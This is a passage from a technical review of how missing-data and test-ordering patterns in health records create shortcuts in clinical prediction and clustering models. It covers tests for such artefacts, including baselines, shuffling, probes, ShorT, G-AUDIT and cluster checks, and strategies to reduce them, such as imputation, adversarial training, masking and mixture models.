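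Comparing causes and clusters among inpatients alone would help separate the effects of illness from those of care setting, because the hospital would have monitored these patients in more similar ways. The Kyoto study is too small for this, since 36 of its 52 inpatients were in the same cluster.

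## Tests for recording artefacts in models and clusters

The Kyoto specialists could compare clusters with causes because they had only 112 patients' charts to read. Developers with hundreds of thousands of patients need tests they can run on the data and the model. Date concordance is one such test, but it covers only the age of a record. Recognition proxies cover only the moment of a doctor's first suspicion. Other tests cover the recording pattern more broadly.

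### Predicting from availability alone

An availability-only baseline is a model that receives the recording pattern but no results. To build one, a developer can:

1. replace the results with the mask, using only what was in the record at the prediction time;
2. add the counts, time gaps and record length that the main model could work out from its own inputs;
3. train this baseline and a model with results on the same patients, then compare both on held-out patients with a model that has only age, sex and type of admission.

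*SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) included a simple baseline of this kind in a benchmark of intensive care models. The researchers predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of stays in MIMIC-IV. Because 11.7% of patients died, random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.117. A linear model reached 0.301 with masks alone and 0.404 with masks and values. The researchers did not optimize either model, and the best model in the benchmark reached 0.579.

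The masks showed whether a variable had any value in a given hour, but not how many values it had, so a baseline with counts might do better. However, the 84 variables included drug infusion rates and ventilation, so the masks probably recorded some treatment as well as testing. As with the earlier baselines, the score shows only how much a model could gain from the shortcut.

Developers can also test the missing values in each column separately. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk in 500,410 UK Biobank participants, measures how strongly missing values in each of 37 predictors are associated with later dementia. It then repeats the calculation, adjusting for age, assessment center, recruitment year and other details. If an association disappears after adjustment, the missing values were probably a proxy for one of these.

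### Shuffling the results but keeping the gaps

To find out whether a trained model uses the results at all, a developer can shuffle them:

1. For each laboratory test, take the results of all held-out patients who had it and redistribute them at random among the same patients.
2. Leave every gap, date and count unchanged.
3. Run the model without retraining it, compare its AUROC with the original, and repeat with several shuffles.

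If a model in the constructed hospital with 1,000 patients has learned only who had a lactate order, its AUROC will stay at 0.71 after any shuffle. The shuffle has to come before imputation and the calculation of summaries such as the day's maximum, because otherwise the imputed values and summaries will still reflect the patient's original results.

An unchanged AUROC after shuffling is easier to interpret than a drop. Shuffling can give a patient a combination of sodium and chloride values that never occurs in reality, and a model may do worse with such values than with none. The AUROC that remains after a shuffle therefore doesn't measure how much the recording pattern contributes. Mislabeling the tests in the Munich cancer study had the same drawback.

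For time series, *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) shuffles one variable's values within a time window and measures how much the model's error rises. In a health record, the developer would have to shuffle results only among the times when staff took a measurement, or the shuffle would also change the mask.

### Adding an order without changing the results

The reverse test changes the mask and holds the values fixed. A developer can change only the indicator, or add an order that should have no effect on the patient. Deleting a lactate result would not work, because it would also remove the value. In the constructed hospital, switching the lactate indicator from 0 to 1 would raise the predicted risk of death from 3.9% to 20.8%, although the patient has not changed.

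Lyu and colleagues tested their TWICE model by writing an order for pantoprazole into intensive care records. Doctors give this drug to prevent stress ulcers in very sick patients, and it should not change potassium, blood pressure or heart rate within hours. If the model treated every order as a sign of illness, its forecasts might change anyway. Only three effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of these exceeded 0.6 percentage points. For comparison, the known side effects of other drugs changed the forecasts by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

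TWICE did worse on a harder version of the test. For patients with high potassium, adding an order for insulin, which lowers potassium, increased the predicted chance of a result below 5.5 mmol/L within four hours by 1.8 points. Adding an order for potassium chloride, which raises potassium, also increased that chance, by 1.3 points. Doctors might order potassium chloride for such a patient if they thought the high result was false, for example because blood cells had burst in the sample. Lyu and colleagues say this pattern is what one would expect if the model treats an order as a sign of the patient's state.

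In two simulated drug trials, no added order changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points. But a single order is a small change to a long record, so this doesn't rule out a strong effect from the whole pattern of orders.

Developers who remove entries need a control, because incomplete input can change a model's behavior. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) tests a model that cites entries in health records as evidence for its predictions. The model was slightly less likely to repeat its citations when the cited entries were hidden than when the same number of uncited entries were hidden (0.863 against 0.880), but its answers were no more sensitive to hiding cited entries than uncited ones. The effect may be small only because other entries contained the same information.

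Tests of how gaps are arranged also need to control for the amount of missing data. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) does this by hiding the same number of points in every pattern it compares. It also places the gaps without regard to values or labels.

All these interventions work even when the test data have the same bias as the training data, as *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out for X-rays.

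### Recovering the mask from an embedding

A probe is a small model that tries to recover a piece of information from another model's embeddings:

1. Freeze the trained prediction model and compute an embedding for each patient.
2. Train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict from the embedding whether the patient had a lactate order.
3. Test it on new patients and compare its score with chance and with a probe of an untrained network.

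The untrained network is a useful comparison because random weights can preserve much of the input. The probe also needs enough training. When Ill and colleagues used probes to predict patient outcomes, training the probes to convergence instead of stopping early improved the score in 132 of 135 runs.

A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about the mask, but the model may not use it. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, one for severity and one for whether lactate was ordered, and the model's final layer gives the second number a weight of zero. A probe would recover the lactate order perfectly, but changing that number would never change a prediction.

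A probe can predict whether a test was ordered even if the model had no access to the mask. Doctors in the constructed hospital order lactate mostly for severely ill patients, so a probe would predict lactate orders with an AUROC of 0.81 from an embedding that contained only the patient's true severity.

### ShorT: changing what a model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested directly whether encoding an attribute affects a model's behavior. Their method, ShorT, uses a network with two outputs, such as one for fluid around the lungs and one for the patient's age. During training, they varied how the age output affected the layers shared by both, so that these layers encoded age more strongly under some settings and less strongly under others.

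They trained 125 such models on chest X-rays. For each, they measured how well a probe could recover age and how much the rates of correct and false alarms varied with age. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, age is probably acting as a shortcut. In the original data, the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was weak (0.22). It rose to 0.67 after they biased the data by dropping many older patients without the condition and many younger patients with it. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant.

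The experiment also shows why a probe alone is not enough to detect a shortcut. Some models trained on the balanced data encoded age about as well as some trained on the biased data, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But performance differed by only 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on biased data.

A model's ability to recognize acne in skin images varied greatly with patient age, and the model encoded age strongly. Changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on this variation, so something else probably caused it.

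Developers could adapt ShorT to health records by making the second output predict which tests doctors ordered. They could measure how much accuracy falls at a hospital with different ordering habits, instead of measuring fairness. Brown and colleagues tested ShorT only on images, so it is unclear how well this would work.

### G-AUDIT: checking the data before training

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, look for possible shortcuts in a dataset instead of a finished model. Their method, G-AUDIT, gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much knowing an attribute A reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y:

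utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the constructed hospital, the uncertainty about death is 0.402 bits, and knowing which patients had a lactate order reduces it to 0.359 bits. The order's utility is the difference, 0.043 bits, before G-AUDIT corrects for chance.

Detectability measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input data. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if the model can detect it and it is related to the outcome. Real risk factors can also meet both conditions, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge the results.

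Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to intensive care mortality, using 34,386 records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They examined 40 attributes from the first 24 hours, including 12 that marked missing values. Many of the most detectable attributes were markers for missing values, partly because of how the input was coded. A missing temperature, for example, appeared as a negative number. Ventilation and drugs such as norepinephrine were also highly detectable.

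To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an easily detected artificial column and varied its utility by changing how often it matched the outcome. They then tested models on patients for whom the column always pointed to the wrong outcome. When the column's utility equalled that of some of the real attributes, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.2.

This is a worst case, not a measured effect of missing values. Once a test becomes routine, it no longer predicts death, but it doesn't predict survival either. The audit also didn't show that any particular mortality model relied on the missing values.

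### ShortKit-ML: combining many detectors

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present software with more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts, mostly by examining embeddings. They tested 12 of these methods on artificial embeddings, controlling how strongly a patient's group affected the values. Three methods reported a shortcut even when the group had no effect. When the effect was small, five methods reported one, including the same three that always do.

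Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed the small effect. Developers should therefore test such detectors on data without a shortcut before using them on health records.

On chest X-rays, probes recovered patients' sex but not their race, although several other methods suggested that race was present. A linear probe's failure to recover the mask therefore doesn't prove that an embedding contains no information about it.

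The methods have been through quite different tests:

| Method | Health records | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-only baseline (Ill and colleagues) | Intensive care | – |
| Added orders (Lyu and colleagues) | Intensive care | – |
| G-AUDIT | Intensive care, clinical notes | Skin |
| ShorT | – | Chest X-rays, skin |
| ShortKit-ML | – | Chest X-rays, celebrity photos |

### Measuring whether two sets of clusters agree

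Tests for clusters often require a comparison between two ways of dividing the same patients. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of patients, so the names of the clusters don't matter:

index = (pairs together in both divisions − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

The maximum is the average number of pairs that each division puts together. The index is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a researcher clusters 100 patients once by their full data and once by the mask alone:

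| | Mask cluster 1 | Mask cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data cluster 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Full-data cluster 2 | 5 | 45 |

A group of 45 patients contains 990 pairs and a group of 5 contains 10, so 2,000 pairs are together in both divisions. Each division puts 2,450 of the 4,950 possible pairs together. By chance, 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950, or about 1,213, would be together in both. The index is therefore

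(2,000 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) = 0.64

This is well below the 90% of patients in matching clusters, because two unrelated divisions of this kind would already match for about half of patients.

### Four checks for clusters

Researchers can start by predicting each patient's cluster from the mask, counts and record length. They train a classifier on some patients, test it on others, and compare its performance with that obtained using shuffled cluster labels. The earlier study of heart failure patients in Oxford did this with empty time windows. Unlike a surrogate tree, such a classifier can combine many weak signs of a recording pattern.

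Researchers can also cluster the mask alone, using the same method and number of clusters, and compare the result with the original clusters using the adjusted Rand index. In the constructed hospital with diseases A and B, the index between the k-means clusters and the 12-test panel is about 0.8. A low index is weaker evidence than a high one, because a mask can contain several patterns. For example, clustering the mask might separate patients by cholesterol tests even though the original clusters follow lactate orders.

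Another check is to recluster only patients with similar amounts of data and see whether the same patients still group together. *Distinct clinical symptom patterns in patients hospitalised with COVID-19* did this with the 12,712 patients who had complete symptom data, about half of those clustered. The new clusters matched the old ones for 89.2% of patients, and only the cluster of patients without fever changed noticeably. This suggests that missing symptoms did not create most of the clusters. Researchers can also recluster a random sample of the same size to see how much disagreement comes from having fewer patients.

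The strongest check is to delete entries from well-documented patients' records until they resemble sparse ones, then assign the patients to the existing clusters again. Any change of cluster must come from the missing data, because the patients themselves have not changed. In the constructed hospital, deleting the panel and filling in normal values would move every patient in the tested cluster to the untested one.

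The effect of missing data on clustering can depend on how values are removed. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues, 2026) clustered 300 recordings of people walking with or without a knee or ankle brace. Three standard methods recovered the brace groups with adjusted Rand indexes of 0.90 to 0.97. The indexes were still 0.90 to 0.95 after the researchers hid random values, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.45 after they removed all values for some joint angles.

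Staff usually order tests in panels, so removing whole panels from a health record is more realistic than deleting scattered results. But a low index after thinning can also mean that the remaining data no longer distinguish the patients. Lost information is the likely reason if patients with thinned records scatter across clusters, but if most of them move into the cluster with sparse records, the clusters probably reflect how much was recorded.

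### Why good scores can hide an artefact

The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each patient, it compares the average distance a to others in the same cluster with the average distance b to patients in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If the researcher in the constructed hospital clusters only the panel's 12 indicators, all tested patients have identical values, as do all untested patients. The mean distance within each cluster (a) is therefore zero, and the silhouette score is 1, the highest possible. *Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (2026) calls such metrics indirect proxies for clinical relevance.

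Cluster stability and differences in survival can be just as misleading, because every random sample of a hospital's patients reflects the same test-ordering habits, and those habits predict death.

In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) used data from 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo to try to reproduce four well-known sepsis groups from an American study. They used consensus clustering, which repeats the analysis on random samples and looks for patients who are repeatedly grouped together. They then compared the new clusters with the groups the same patients would be assigned to under the American definitions. Agreement was low, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.21 to 0.27.

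Even in Stockholm, where agreement was lowest, mortality ranged from 5% to 33% across the four groups. Yoon and colleagues point out that one would expect any clustering of this kind to produce differences in mortality.

Recording differences may have contributed to the poor agreement. More than 20% of values were missing for 21 of the 29 variables in the American data, compared with 13 in Stockholm and 8 in Oxford. But the researchers did not compare the clusters with the patterns of missing values, and patients may also have reached the hospitals at different stages of sepsis.

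### When illness explains the match

Clusters can match the mask closely and still be correct, because severe illness can affect both. Suppose a researcher clusters the 1,000 patients in the constructed hospital perfectly by severity, without using any information about lactate orders. The adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the orders would still be 0.53.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing patients who are equally ill but have different records. In the constructed hospital, 160 severely ill patients had a lactate order and 40 did not. All 200 will be grouped together if the clusters reflect severity, but the 40 will be grouped with the healthier patients if the clusters reflect ordering. A clinician's rating, as in the New York anesthesia study, would be a suitable measure of severity.

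Researchers can also test whether the clusters differ in a result left out of the clustering. The usual permutation test shuffles the cluster labels among all patients and checks whether the real difference is larger than the differences after shuffling. *Two-sample Testing with Block-wise Missingness in Multi-source Data* (2025) proves that this can give false positives when groups have different patterns of missing data, even if patients with the same pattern don't differ between groups. Shuffling labels only among patients with the same tests missing avoids this problem, provided missingness depends on the patients' values in a similar way in both groups.

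## Ways to reduce the shortcut

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the recording pattern from a prediction model or make better use of it. Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider using the pattern, and several recent models have components designed to do so. The Munich cancer model, by contrast, was designed to exclude the choice of tests from its inputs.

Knowing which tests were ordered can help a model, because an order reflects the judgment of someone who saw the patient and may have noticed things that nobody wrote down. A model without this information is often less accurate at the hospital that supplied the data. Trying to remove the information may also fail, because imputed values can reveal which results were missing.

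The argument for limiting the shortcut is that test orders may not exist yet when staff need the prediction, or may mean something different at another hospital. In Groenwold's simulation, the model with a missing-value indicator was much less accurate when patients were tested at random.

Which argument is stronger depends on the model's purpose. Sun and colleagues work with a score that nurse managers at Duke University Hospital check at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. to find ward patients who may deteriorate within 12 hours. If a doctor ordered a blood gas test at 5 a.m., a manager who hasn't seen the patient can use that information, but the doctor already has it.

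| Purpose | Reasonable treatment of the recording pattern |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients at one hospital with stable practices | Use it, and retest the model when practices change |
| Warning staff before they suspect a problem | Leave out orders and other signs of suspicion |
| Predicting risk at other hospitals | Limit it, or retrain and test the model at each hospital |
| Finding disease subtypes | Limit it, unless the disease itself explains the pattern |

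### Five strategies for missing tests

Sun and colleagues compared ways of handling missing results in 105,198 hospital stays at Duke between 2014 and 2016. In 4.7% of the stays, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward within a week. The inputs were age, sex, race and 12 laboratory tests. Staff measure five of the tests regularly, including sodium and white blood cells, and about half of those values were missing. Doctors order the other seven more selectively, and about 90% of those values were missing.

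Patients who deteriorated were much more likely to have had the selective tests. Staff measured arterial oxygen pressure at least once in 70.8% of these patients but in only 15.8% of the others. For lactate, the figures were 40.0% and 14.5%.

| Strategy | What replaces a missing result |
|---|---|
| Mean imputation | The average of the recorded results |
| Conditional imputation | A random draw based on the patient's other data |
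| Normal-value imputation | The middle of the normal range |
| Categories | "Unknown", alongside "low", "normal" and "high" |
| Missingness embedding | Numbers that the network learns for a missing result |

The researchers tried the first four strategies, with and without carrying the last result forward, in three models: a logistic regression, a simple neural network that processed one 12-hour block at a time, and a recurrent network that used each patient's data over time. Without any laboratory tests, the AUROCs were 0.64, 0.715 and 0.732, respectively. Adding the tests generally improved all three.

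Conditional imputation did worst in every model. In the recurrent network, categories and embeddings did best, and both encode exactly which results are missing. In the other two models, the best strategy was to carry the last result forward and fill any remaining gaps with normal values. This assumes that doctors skip a test when they expect a normal result.

These results support the view that missing tests contain useful information. But the evaluation used patients from the same hospital and years as the training data, so it favors whichever missing-data strategy best conveys that hospital's ordering habits. Sun and colleagues suggest tuning the strategy during development, but a developer who tunes it by AUROC at one hospital may select the strategy that produces the strongest shortcut.

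### Models designed to use missing data

*Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) uses missing data more directly. Its model combines structured data, chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries from 20,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. About 35% of the patients had no eligible discharge summary. Of the patients with all four kinds of data, 20.7% returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest.

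The model turns the list of available sources into an embedding, which controls how much weight each source gets. After training, the researchers group held-out patients by which sources they have and measure the average error in each group. If this error is large enough, they add it to the predictions:

corrected risk = predicted risk + average of (outcome − predicted risk) for patients with the same sources

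For example, if the model predicts an average risk of 15% for patients with data from all four sources but 20% of them return, recalibrating for that group adds five percentage points to each patient's predicted risk.

The missingness-aware step for combining sources raised the AUROC by 0.022 to 0.036 across five prediction tasks in two databases. This step also used a more flexible network instead of simply joining the inputs, so accounting for missingness may not explain the whole gain. The full model predicted readmission in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.741 for the best competing method.

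A correction based on which data sources are available is likely to be wrong if the reason sources are missing changes. For example, if a radiology department stopped sending its reports to the database, patients who had had scans would get the correction for patients without reports. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet assessed the model on data missing at random or for nonclinical reasons.

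Liang and colleagues' 2026 model, which uses running counts and the timing of notes, predicted death after the first 72 hours of intensive care with an AUROC of 0.886. GRU-D, which uses the mask and time gaps but no notes, reached 0.844. Without text, the 2026 model reached 0.857, so most of its advantage over GRU-D came from the notes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of what staff wrote from the effect of when they wrote it.

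Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested their model at other hospitals, without retraining it. They first trained a generator on intensive care records from Boston to produce artificial patients with both laboratory values and masks. They then trained a second network on these artificial patients to predict hidden laboratory results. For comparison, they trained the second network directly on real records, and on artificial patients whose values and masks came from separate generators. The table shows the typical error, scaled by each test's range:

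| Training data | Error in Boston | Error in a multi-hospital database |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.200 | 0.235 |
| Artificial, values and masks separate | 0.238 | 0.242 |
| Artificial, values and masks together | 0.193 | 0.204 |

Keeping the link between values and masks improved accuracy even at hospitals with different ordering habits. The version without the link lost the least accuracy when moved to those hospitals, but it was much less accurate to begin with. This is some of the better evidence for using the recording pattern. However, the model predicted only the results of tests that doctors had ordered, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same approach would reliably predict death or deterioration.

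### Restricting inputs to routine measurements

A developer who wants to limit the shortcut can start with the inputs:

1. Find out what prompts staff to record each item, and keep those they collect from every patient on a schedule.
2. Keep one value for each scheduled time, so that extra measurements and their number don't enter the model.
3. Train an availability-only baseline on what remains, to check how much the recording pattern still predicts.

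Few items are collected evenly across patients. At Duke, even for the five regular tests, patients who deteriorated had about 25% more results per day in the hospital. When the recurrent network received only these tests, it still performed best with the strategies that revealed which results were missing.

Leaving out the seven selective tests may reduce accuracy only modestly. On their own, they did not predict deterioration significantly better than the five regular tests, although using all 12 worked better than using either set.

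Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, tested a stricter rule, which was to drop every column with any missing values. They trained models on general practice records from London and tested them on records from North East England. The rule removed all laboratory results and left items such as sex, smoking, treatments and earlier diagnoses. The table shows the C-index, where 0.5 is guessing:

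| Outcome | Complete columns only | Best method using all columns |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.630 | 0.762 |
| Death from any cause | 0.695 | 0.706 |
| Cardiovascular disease in diabetes | 0.563 | 0.574 |

Dropping the laboratory results substantially reduced accuracy only for kidney disease. Doctors diagnose it largely from blood and urine tests, so past results are direct evidence of it. But patients who are tested more often are also more likely to be diagnosed, so part of the lost accuracy may have come from predicting who would be tested.

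### Filling every gap and hiding the mask

Another approach keeps the selective tests but tries to make every record look complete, as in the Munich cancer study. A developer can do this as follows:

1. Train an imputation model on the inputs, without using the outcome.
2. Fill every gap, and apply exactly the same procedure when the prediction model is in use.
3. Remove the indicators, counts and time gaps.
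4. Train a classifier to tell imputed values from real ones. If it succeeds, the mask is still in the data.

Random draws can help with the last step. If their spread is realistic, they vary much as real results do, unlike estimates from the fixed formulas that Le Morvan and colleagues studied.

Imputation assumes that the recorded data account for any difference between measured and missing values, which is often false in health records. In the constructed hospital with 1,000 patients, two thirds of those with a lactate order are severely ill, compared with 5% of those without one. Unless the other inputs explain this difference, an imputation model trained on the tested patients will overestimate lactate in the untested ones. Imputation would then hide the ordering habits but also blur a real difference in severity between the two groups.

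Conditional imputation, the worst strategy in Sun and colleagues' comparison, used random draws of this kind. It may have done badly because it hid useful information about test orders, or because the imputed values were wrong. An AUROC from a single hospital can't distinguish between these explanations.

Developers also need to be able to run the imputation when the model is in use. Hong and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a British cardiovascular risk score. Its developers built the score using multiple imputation that included the outcome. In use, the score fills missing values with averages for the patient's age and sex, so they are imputed differently from the values it was built on.

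### Training a network to discard the mask

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the mask from a model's embeddings. A network called the encoder computes the embeddings, and a second network, the adversary, tries to recover the mask from them. Training alternates between two steps. The adversary gets better at recovering the mask, and then the encoder changes to reduce

outcome error − λ × adversary's error

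The number λ sets how much prediction accuracy the developer will give up to hide the mask. After training, the developer should test whether a new probe can predict the mask from the embeddings, because the encoder may have learned to hide it only from the adversary used in training.

Javer and colleagues found that clusters of heart failure patients partly reflected the length of the patients' records. They added an adversary to their autoencoder, which reduced this bias in all the cases they tested.

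Adversarial training can also make the encoder discard information about real illness. Suppose an encoder in the constructed hospital receives the patients' true severity but not their test orders. Severely ill patients are eight times as likely to have a lactate order, so any trace of severity in the embedding helps the adversary predict the orders. The encoder has to discard severity completely to reduce the adversary to guessing. The model would then predict an 8% risk of death for everyone, with an AUROC of 0.5.

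A developer can keep the encoder from discarding severity by letting the adversary compare only patients who are equally ill, according to a clinician's rating or a score from routine bedside observations. Within such a group, severity doesn't help predict who had the test, so the encoder has no reason to remove it. If the rating or score misses an aspect of illness that also prompts testing, the encoder will still be pushed to discard that aspect.

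### Training on varied masks

Developers can also hide some recorded entries at random each time a patient's record comes up in training. The outcome stays the same, so the network learns to predict it from many subsets of the patient's data. Hiding whole panels resembles real gaps more closely than hiding scattered results.

Hiding some test orders makes a model less dependent on any one test, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. In the constructed hospital, hiding half of the lactate orders has the same effect on the data as halving the number of tests. Patients with a visible order are still at much higher risk than the rest, although the gap is smaller because some tested patients now look untested. Nobody can add real results for patients who were never tested.

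Hiding entries selectively would work better. If the developer hid seven of every eight orders for severely ill patients and none for the others, 10% of each group would have a visible order. Mortality would be 8% whether or not a patient had a visible order, so the presence of an order would not help predict death. But the developer would have to know which patients were severely ill, and would lose 140 of the 240 results.

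*Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AID-MAE, a model that hides a random quarter of the recorded values during the first stage of training. Its encoder receives only the remaining recorded values, with no imputed values or markers for missing ones. However, each value has a position that identifies its test and time slot, so the encoder can still detect which tests a patient had.

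On MIMIC-IV, AID-MAE predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.867 for a model based on decision trees and 0.864 for DuETT. Hiding from 12.5% to 75% of the values changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. These results don't measure how much hiding values would help if doctors changed their recording habits, because the test patients had the same recording pattern as the training patients.

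The researchers also applied the trained network to a smaller dataset with 27 of the original variables and no vasopressor data. Without training the encoder further, they used its embeddings to predict death with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.709 for DuETT. After further training on the new data, the AUROCs were 0.786 for AID-MAE and 0.778 for DuETT. AID-MAE evidently still works when columns are missing. But the smaller dataset comes from earlier years at the same Boston hospital, so the network was not tested at a new hospital. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles informative missingness only implicitly.

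### A test with changed missingness

Hong and colleagues' own model, MissCVAE, uses the mask but is designed to limit how much its predictions depend on it. One network compresses the mask into an embedding, with a penalty that discourages it from treating each pattern of missing values as a separate case. A second network combines this embedding with the recorded values to produce another embedding. A survival model uses both embeddings to predict risk over time.

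They tested it on artificial patients whose hidden health and lifestyle affected their risk factors, their outcomes and which of 15 risk factors were missing. Because they had generated the data, they could compare each predicted risk curve with the true one. In one test, some patterns of missing values never appeared in training. In another, they changed how missingness depended on health between the training and test data. Lower errors are better:

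| Method | Same missingness | New patterns | Changed missingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete columns only | 0.512 | 0.718 | 0.512 |
| Complete columns and the mask | 0.374 | 0.490 | 0.444 |
| Imputation by regression | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Missing-value indicators | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| MissCVAE | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.163 |

Missing-value indicators gave better predictions than imputation until missingness changed, then slightly worse ones. MissCVAE's performance dropped less, but its lead over imputation after the change was only 0.003, smaller than the variation between simulation runs.

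The change was also fairly mild. Even afterward, adding the mask to the complete columns reduced the error from 0.512 to 0.444, so missing values must still have been a useful sign of health. Groenwold's random testing policy removed that link altogether and harmed performance much more.

The researchers also hid inputs from individual artificial patients to see how much the predictions changed. Predictions changed most in models that use the mask, though less in MissCVAE than in the others. Imputation gave steadier predictions but could underestimate the risk of very ill patients when many values were missing.

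On real data from North East England, no method was consistently best. For kidney disease, MissCVAE and missing-value indicators ranked patients about equally well (C-indexes of 0.761 and 0.762). MissCVAE's predicted probabilities fitted the outcomes better, and they fitted better still when the survival model did not receive the mask's embedding directly. For death from any cause, missing-value indicators ranked patients slightly better than MissCVAE (0.706 against 0.700). General practices in the two regions may have similar testing habits, which would make the move between regions an easy test.

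### The same accuracy, different patients

A method can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still harm some patients. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) simulated a population in which about 1% of people belonged to a disadvantaged group in whom the disease presented differently. They considered three reasons for missing data: poor access to care, testing guidelines designed for the majority, and doctors who record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal.

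When poor access to care caused the missing data, two versions of multiple imputation had similar AUROCs overall, but the version that used group membership to estimate missing values scored 0.1 higher in the disadvantaged group. When guidelines caused the missing data, that version did worse than the one that ignored group membership. Adding missing-value indicators did harm when access was poor but helped when doctors recorded only suspicious results, because only then does a missing result suggest good health.

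The researchers then predicted death within a week for 36,296 intensive care patients in Boston, using laboratory results from the first day. The AUROC was 0.742 with ordinary multiple imputation and 0.738 when the imputation also used group membership. Adding missing-value indicators to the second method raised it to 0.786.

The two versions without indicators were almost equally accurate. But if the hospital had given extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, using group membership would have halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap between Black patients and others in how often the model missed those who died. However, the version that used group membership had the smallest such gap between women and men.

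Black patients had fewer test orders on the first day than other patients (5.2 vs. 5.9), and women had fewer than men (5.5 vs. 6.0). These figures aren't adjusted for severity, so the differences may partly reflect medical need. Patients who died had more orders than those who survived (7.6 vs. 5.7) but fewer distinct tests (37.2 vs. 40.8). The same patient can therefore appear to be at higher risk based on the number of orders but at lower risk based on indicators of which tests were done.

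Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers try several imputation methods and compare the results for each group, since the overall AUROC can't show which patients get worse predictions. They don't claim that the gaps they found between groups will appear in other datasets.

### Mixture models that include the mask

Clustering methods can also use the mask or try to remove its influence. Sportisse, Marbac and colleagues have developed mixture models, which estimate how likely each patient is to belong to each cluster, for values that are missing not at random. In the simplest kind, the chance that a value is missing depends only on the patient's cluster. The probability of a record is then

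Σ_k π_k × f_k(recorded values) × Π_j p_kj^R_j × (1 − p_kj)^(1 − R_j)

π_k is the share of patients in cluster k, f_k describes the values in that cluster, p_kj is the chance that a patient in that cluster has test j, and R_j is the mask for that test. If p_kj is the same in every cluster, the mask does not affect which cluster a patient is assigned to.

Suppose the constructed hospital's patients form two clusters, those who are severely ill and those who are not. One patient has a blood pressure reading that is twice as common among the severely ill as among the others, which gives the patient a 33% chance of being in the severely ill cluster. If a doctor ordered a lactate test, the chance rises to 80%, because doctors order the test for 80% of the severely ill and 10% of the others. If no doctor ordered it, the chance falls to 10%.

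Treating a missing test order as evidence of milder illness is correct if clinicians order the test because a patient is severely ill, and it lets the model learn from the absence of a test. But for severely ill patients who weren't tested, the evidence of severe illness from their other results has to be 4.5 times as strong to offset the missing order. The model may therefore place them in the healthier cluster and hide a real difference in severity.

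The formula also treats tests within a cluster as independent, which is false for panels. If doctors ordered a 12-test panel in the same proportions as lactate, the model would multiply the odds of severe illness by 8 for each test, or by about 69 billion in total. Using one indicator for the whole panel avoids this.

Even a single test order may reflect a ward's routine rather than a patient's illness, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Researchers can let p_kj vary between wards or hospitals, so that the model attributes local habits to the place instead of the cluster. This works only if each type of patient appears in more than one place.

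### Similarities between time series

Mikalsen and colleagues extended this idea to repeated measurements with a time-series kernel, which is a formula that gives a similarity score for any two patients. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit many mixture models, each to a random selection of patients, tests and time periods, and with varying numbers of clusters.
2. In the version for informative missingness, include the mask in each mixture along with the values.
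3. For each model, multiply two patients' probabilities of belonging to each cluster and add up the products.
4. Add these scores over all the models, and use the total for clustering.

If one patient has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two clusters and another has 0.8 and 0.2, that model contributes 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. It would contribute only 0.18 for the first patient and a third with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

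Combining many models makes the similarities between patients less dependent on one choice of settings or starting point, but it doesn't remove artefacts of how the data were recorded. The method relies on patients with similar gaps in their data being similar in a way that matters. In intensive care, it could group patients whom doctors monitored closely because they were unstable. It could equally group patients by ward routine, or by length of stay if researchers pad short stays with missing values.

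Leaving the mask out of the mixtures reduces this risk. But cluster membership is then uncertain for patients with few recorded values, and the similarity scores may miss a severe illness that shows up in the data mainly through which tests doctors ordered.

### Correcting for differences between hospitals

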